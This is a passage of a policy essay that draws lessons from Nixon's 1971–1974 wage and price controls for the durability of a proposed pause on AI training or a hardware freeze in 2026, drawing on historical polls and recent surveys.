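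Nixon had another reason besides the election. Abrams and Butkiewicz argue, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2016), that he wanted the controls to take headlines away from the decision to stop exchanging dollars for gold, which looked like a defeat. A referee of their paper complains in Econlib (2019) that it leaves out where George Shultz, then Nixon's budget director, stood on controls.

Groups that later opposed the programme also put pressure on Nixon. Kosters and Ahalt recount that the Business Council, an association of company leaders, criticised him in October 1970 for taking no direct action on wages and prices. Profits had suffered for two years because companies could not fully pass on higher labour costs. George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, said he would accept controls if they were fair to workers.

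### Labour walks out

Meany soon came to think the controls were unfair. On March 22, 1972, he and three of the other four union members left the Pay Board. According to Time, the board had just cut the first-year raise for West Coast dockworkers from 20.6 to 14.9 percent. Meany refused to be "window dressing" for a system he thought held down wages to protect profits. The next day, in *Remarks About the Resignation of George Meany From the Pay Board*, Nixon (1972) replied that only 17 percent of America's 80 million wage earners belonged to the AFL-CIO. He kept all the rules in force and turned the board into a smaller public body.

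The walkout did little immediate damage. Work stoppages that May were at a 30-year low for the month, according to Time's *The Year of Peace* (1972). But many large union contracts were due to expire in 1973, and officials wanted the unions to help hold down the next round of raises. Kosters and Ahalt call this a significant reason for Phase III's looser rules. Union leaders returned, this time as members of an advisory committee.

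Meany could leave the board, but his members were still subject to its rules. An AI company that left a voluntary pause could resume training at once, which would give its rivals a reason to leave too. A legal limit would be more durable, though politicians might still loosen it to regain a company's cooperation.

Several officials also wanted to get rid of the controls on principle. Shultz, who had succeeded Connally at the Treasury, and Herbert Stein, Nixon's chief economist, preferred free markets. According to Time's *That Championship Season*, they said they had deliberately made the Phase III rules ambiguous so that companies and unions would have to guess how far they could go. Investors were not reassured, and share prices fell by about 2 percent in six trading days.

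Nixon announced Phase III two months after he won re-election, as one would expect if he had adopted controls for electoral reasons. But officials also expected moderate inflation in 1973, as most professional forecasters did, and had always described the controls as temporary. So they might have relaxed the rules that winter even without an election.

### The freeze that voters were supposed to like

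In the spring of 1973 food prices rose week after week, and Congress wanted stronger action. Nixon was also trying to survive the Watergate scandal. *Before Nixon's Second Freeze* (Mitchell, 2013) describes tapes from that spring on which Connally, no longer in the government, and the pollster Alfred Sindlinger appear as the main supporters of another freeze. Sindlinger expected it to have a good "psychological" effect on the country. Roy Ash, the new budget director, warned that a freeze was easier to start than to end gracefully. On May 20 Nixon told his chief of staff that a president sometimes had to act for political reasons even when the economics were bad.

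On June 7 Connally telephoned Nixon, and the Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* (2011) lists opposition to a freeze from labour and industry among the topics of the call. Nixon went ahead with a freeze six days later, against the advice of his economists.

Nixon got little credit for the freeze, according to The Summer Daily's *Reaction unfavorable to Nixon's economic plans* (1973). Gardner Ackley, an economist at the University of Michigan, said Nixon had waited too long. Leonard Woodcock, the head of the car workers' union, predicted shortages and black markets in food. The Speaker of the House thought the freeze was too narrow. One reporter wrote that Nixon might have made controls a permanent part of the economy, but they ended less than eleven months later.

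### Congress lets the law lapse

By early 1974 Nixon wanted to keep mandatory controls only in medical care and construction, where he expected prices to jump. In April Muskie told the Senate that the record of the past three years had made the word "control" anathema to labour, business and many consumers (*The Cost of Living Act of 1974*, Muskie 1974). He believed Congress should keep some standby powers, but the banking committees of both houses had already voted against them. His bill would have set up only an agency to monitor prices.

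Rising inflation then made some senators nervous about the November elections. Senate Democrats voted to support a limited extension of the president's powers, according to news summaries from the time reproduced in Ultimate70s' *Wednesday April 24, 1974* (1974). But unions, businesses, conservatives and most liberals opposed renewal (Ultimate70s, *Saturday April 27, 1974*, 1974), and the Senate decisively rejected a proposal to let the administration reimpose controls (Ultimate70s, *Wednesday May 1, 1974*, 1974). In his *Statement About the Termination of the Economic Stabilization Program* (1974), Nixon regretted that Congress had not passed his proposals but said the controls had increasingly become obstacles to the economy.

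### Why the idea outlived the programme

Surveys from before, during and after the programme show that economists turned against controls while the public did not. Poole, Rasche and Wheelock (2013), in *The Great Inflation*, cite two surveys of economists from the first freeze, and *Exorcising Inflation-Mindedness* (1998) collects nine Gallup polls and later surveys of economists. A newspaper index at the University of Northern Iowa lists a Gallup poll from Phase II. Gallup asked a similar question after the wartime controls ended, and Napolitan News Service (2024) has asked one since.

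| Date | Who answered | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1947 | Public | For restoring rationing and price controls on some products | 50% (42% against) |
| September 1971 | Members of the National Association of Business Economists | For wage and price controls or guidelines | Nearly 93% |
| October 1971 | Members of the American Economic Association | For the freeze | 61% |
| January 1972 | Public | Unhappy with how price controls were working | 55% |
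| 1974 to 1981 | Public, in nine polls | For bringing wage and price controls back | 50.3% on average |
| 1976 | National sample of economists | Against controls | 72% |
| 1990 | Economists, in a follow-up survey | Against controls | 74% |
| August 2024 | 1,000 registered voters | For federal limits on companies that raise prices too fast | 62% |

The 1971 and 1972 dates are those of the newspaper reports, and Poole and colleagues give no sample sizes for the two surveys of that year. The 93 percent is less striking than it looks because it includes economists who wanted only guidelines, which can be voluntary. Both surveys also came during the programme's most successful months. The later surveys asked different economists different questions, so they cannot show exactly how many changed their minds. Still, a move from 61 percent in favour of the freeze to 72 percent against controls is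 too large to dismiss.

Public support for controls varied little between 1974 and 1981, although inflation fell and then rose again. Some of the 55 percent who were unhappy in January 1972 may have wanted stricter controls rather than an end to them.

One explanation is that people like the promised result and do not think about the side effects. A Gallup (2008) survey of 1,013 adults found that 53 percent supported price controls on petrol. Bet On It's *Price Controls on Gas* points out that 79 percent of the public opposed petrol rationing, which price controls tend to cause. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32 percent wanted controls and rejected rationing. Politicians who impose controls because they poll well can expect blame when shortages arrive.

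People may also have had better reasons to favor controls. Many could remember the first freeze, when prices stopped rising and the shops stayed full. In the late 1970s, the main alternative for reducing inflation was a recession. Poll percentages don't show whether people favored controls for informed reasons like these or because they wanted lower prices.

### What Americans think about slowing AI

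In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and most of the rest thought the pace was about right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Democrats (76 percent) and most Republicans (54 percent) thought it was developing too quickly. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points.

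Labow reports no poll question about a pause or any other specific limit, and people who think AI is moving too fast may want different things. About eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, says he fears self-driving trucks will take his job. A training pause might not help him, because companies could keep using the models they already had. A hardware freeze would do more for someone worried about electricity bills. A training pause best suits people who fear losing control of future models.

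A pollster who asked about a six-month pause without mentioning any drawbacks might well find a majority in favour, as pollsters do for price controls. It would be more useful to ask the same people whether they would still support the pause if it delayed new medical research, lowered the value of their pensions or let China catch up. Even then, they would be guessing how they would feel about drawbacks nobody has yet experienced.

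Neither party can count on winning many votes by slowing AI down. Only 31 percent of people approve of how President Trump handles AI, but the Democrats have gained little from that. On AI, 23 percent trust the Democrats more, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither party to do a good job.

### Company leaders and politicians

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call for slower development, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Their support was mostly for the general direction. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that parts of the plan needed another look. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also favoured independent evaluators but wanted companies to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI".

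In 1970, when rising wages were squeezing their profits, business leaders wanted action on wages and prices. By 1973 the controls were squeezing profits, and industry opposed another freeze. AI companies might similarly support limits in general but oppose one that delayed their next model. Many of their employees have publicly asked for a way to pace development, which could make such a reversal awkward.

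Nvidia has different interests from its customers. A hardware freeze would stop it from selling chips to the companies covered, while a training pause would hurt it only if customers ordered fewer chips. White lists Nvidia among the companies expected at a British meeting on AI safety, but that is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its sales.

Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Slightly under half of American adults consider competition with China a very important goal for AI policy, so this argument may matter more in Washington than to the public. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's proposal by accusing American organisations of "fearmongering", and China has no plans to slow down. But its minister of state security has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, so Chinese leaders may have their own reasons to want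 some limits.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Their voters are more worried than Republicans about the speed of AI, but Trump could veto a pause, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. His opposition may not last. Nixon imposed controls less than a month after calling them a scheme to socialise America. He could act that fast only because Congress had given him the power a year earlier, against his wishes. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would put a president in a similar position.

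The act's slower measures would also take effect at a politically convenient time. If Congress passed the act in the spring of 2027, an 18-month delay would mean most of them started in the autumn of 2028, shortly before the presidential election. The governing party could take credit for slowing AI before voters had felt many of the drawbacks. As in 1973, the harder decisions about keeping the limits would come after the election.

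### Who would notice a pause

The wage and price controls affected nearly every household. Workers went without promised raises during the first freeze. Shoppers paid steadier prices but later could not always find beef, so voters could judge the programme each week at the supermarket.

During a training pause, existing models would keep working, and few people would miss a model that nobody had trained. The main losers would be a few AI companies, their investors and users waiting for better models. Some of those users, such as patients who need a new treatment, could have a great deal at stake, but they would not know whether the pause had delayed that treatment.

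Voters would therefore have less reason to demand an end to a training pause than they had to resent empty shelves under price controls. They would also see little evidence that the pause was working, because its benefit would be an accident that did not happen. The companies, by contrast, would know roughly how much they were losing and could afford to lobby. In 1974 organised opposition prevailed even though half the public still liked the idea of controls, so a 64 percent majority worried about the speed of AI would do little to protect a pause.

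In 1974 almost every organised group wanted the price controls gone, but AI companies might not lobby together against a pause. The company with the best model could want to keep the pause while its rivals tried to end it.

Voters would also be slower to notice if politicians relaxed the rules too early. In 1973 rising food prices made Phase III unpopular within months. After a training pause, the first new frontier model might take months to appear, and most people would have no simple way to tell whether it was more dangerous. Public pressure to bring back the pause would probably come only after a serious incident. A training pause could therefore end without a second freeze like the one that followed Phase III.

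A short training pause with a fixed end date looks politically easier to keep than a price freeze of the same length, because few people would feel its effects. A long pause could be harder to keep, since the companies' losses would grow and any sign of Chinese progress would give them a strong argument for ending it.

A hardware freeze would affect more people. Construction workers would lose jobs, and customers might pay more for AI as demand outgrew the supply of chips. But residents who dislike data centres would benefit directly and could defend the freeze in local elections. The Sanders bill, which would halt data centre construction with no end date, could draw some of that support. Customers might also defend a research cap, because it would leave AI companies with more computing power to serve them, and they would lose some of it when the cap ended.
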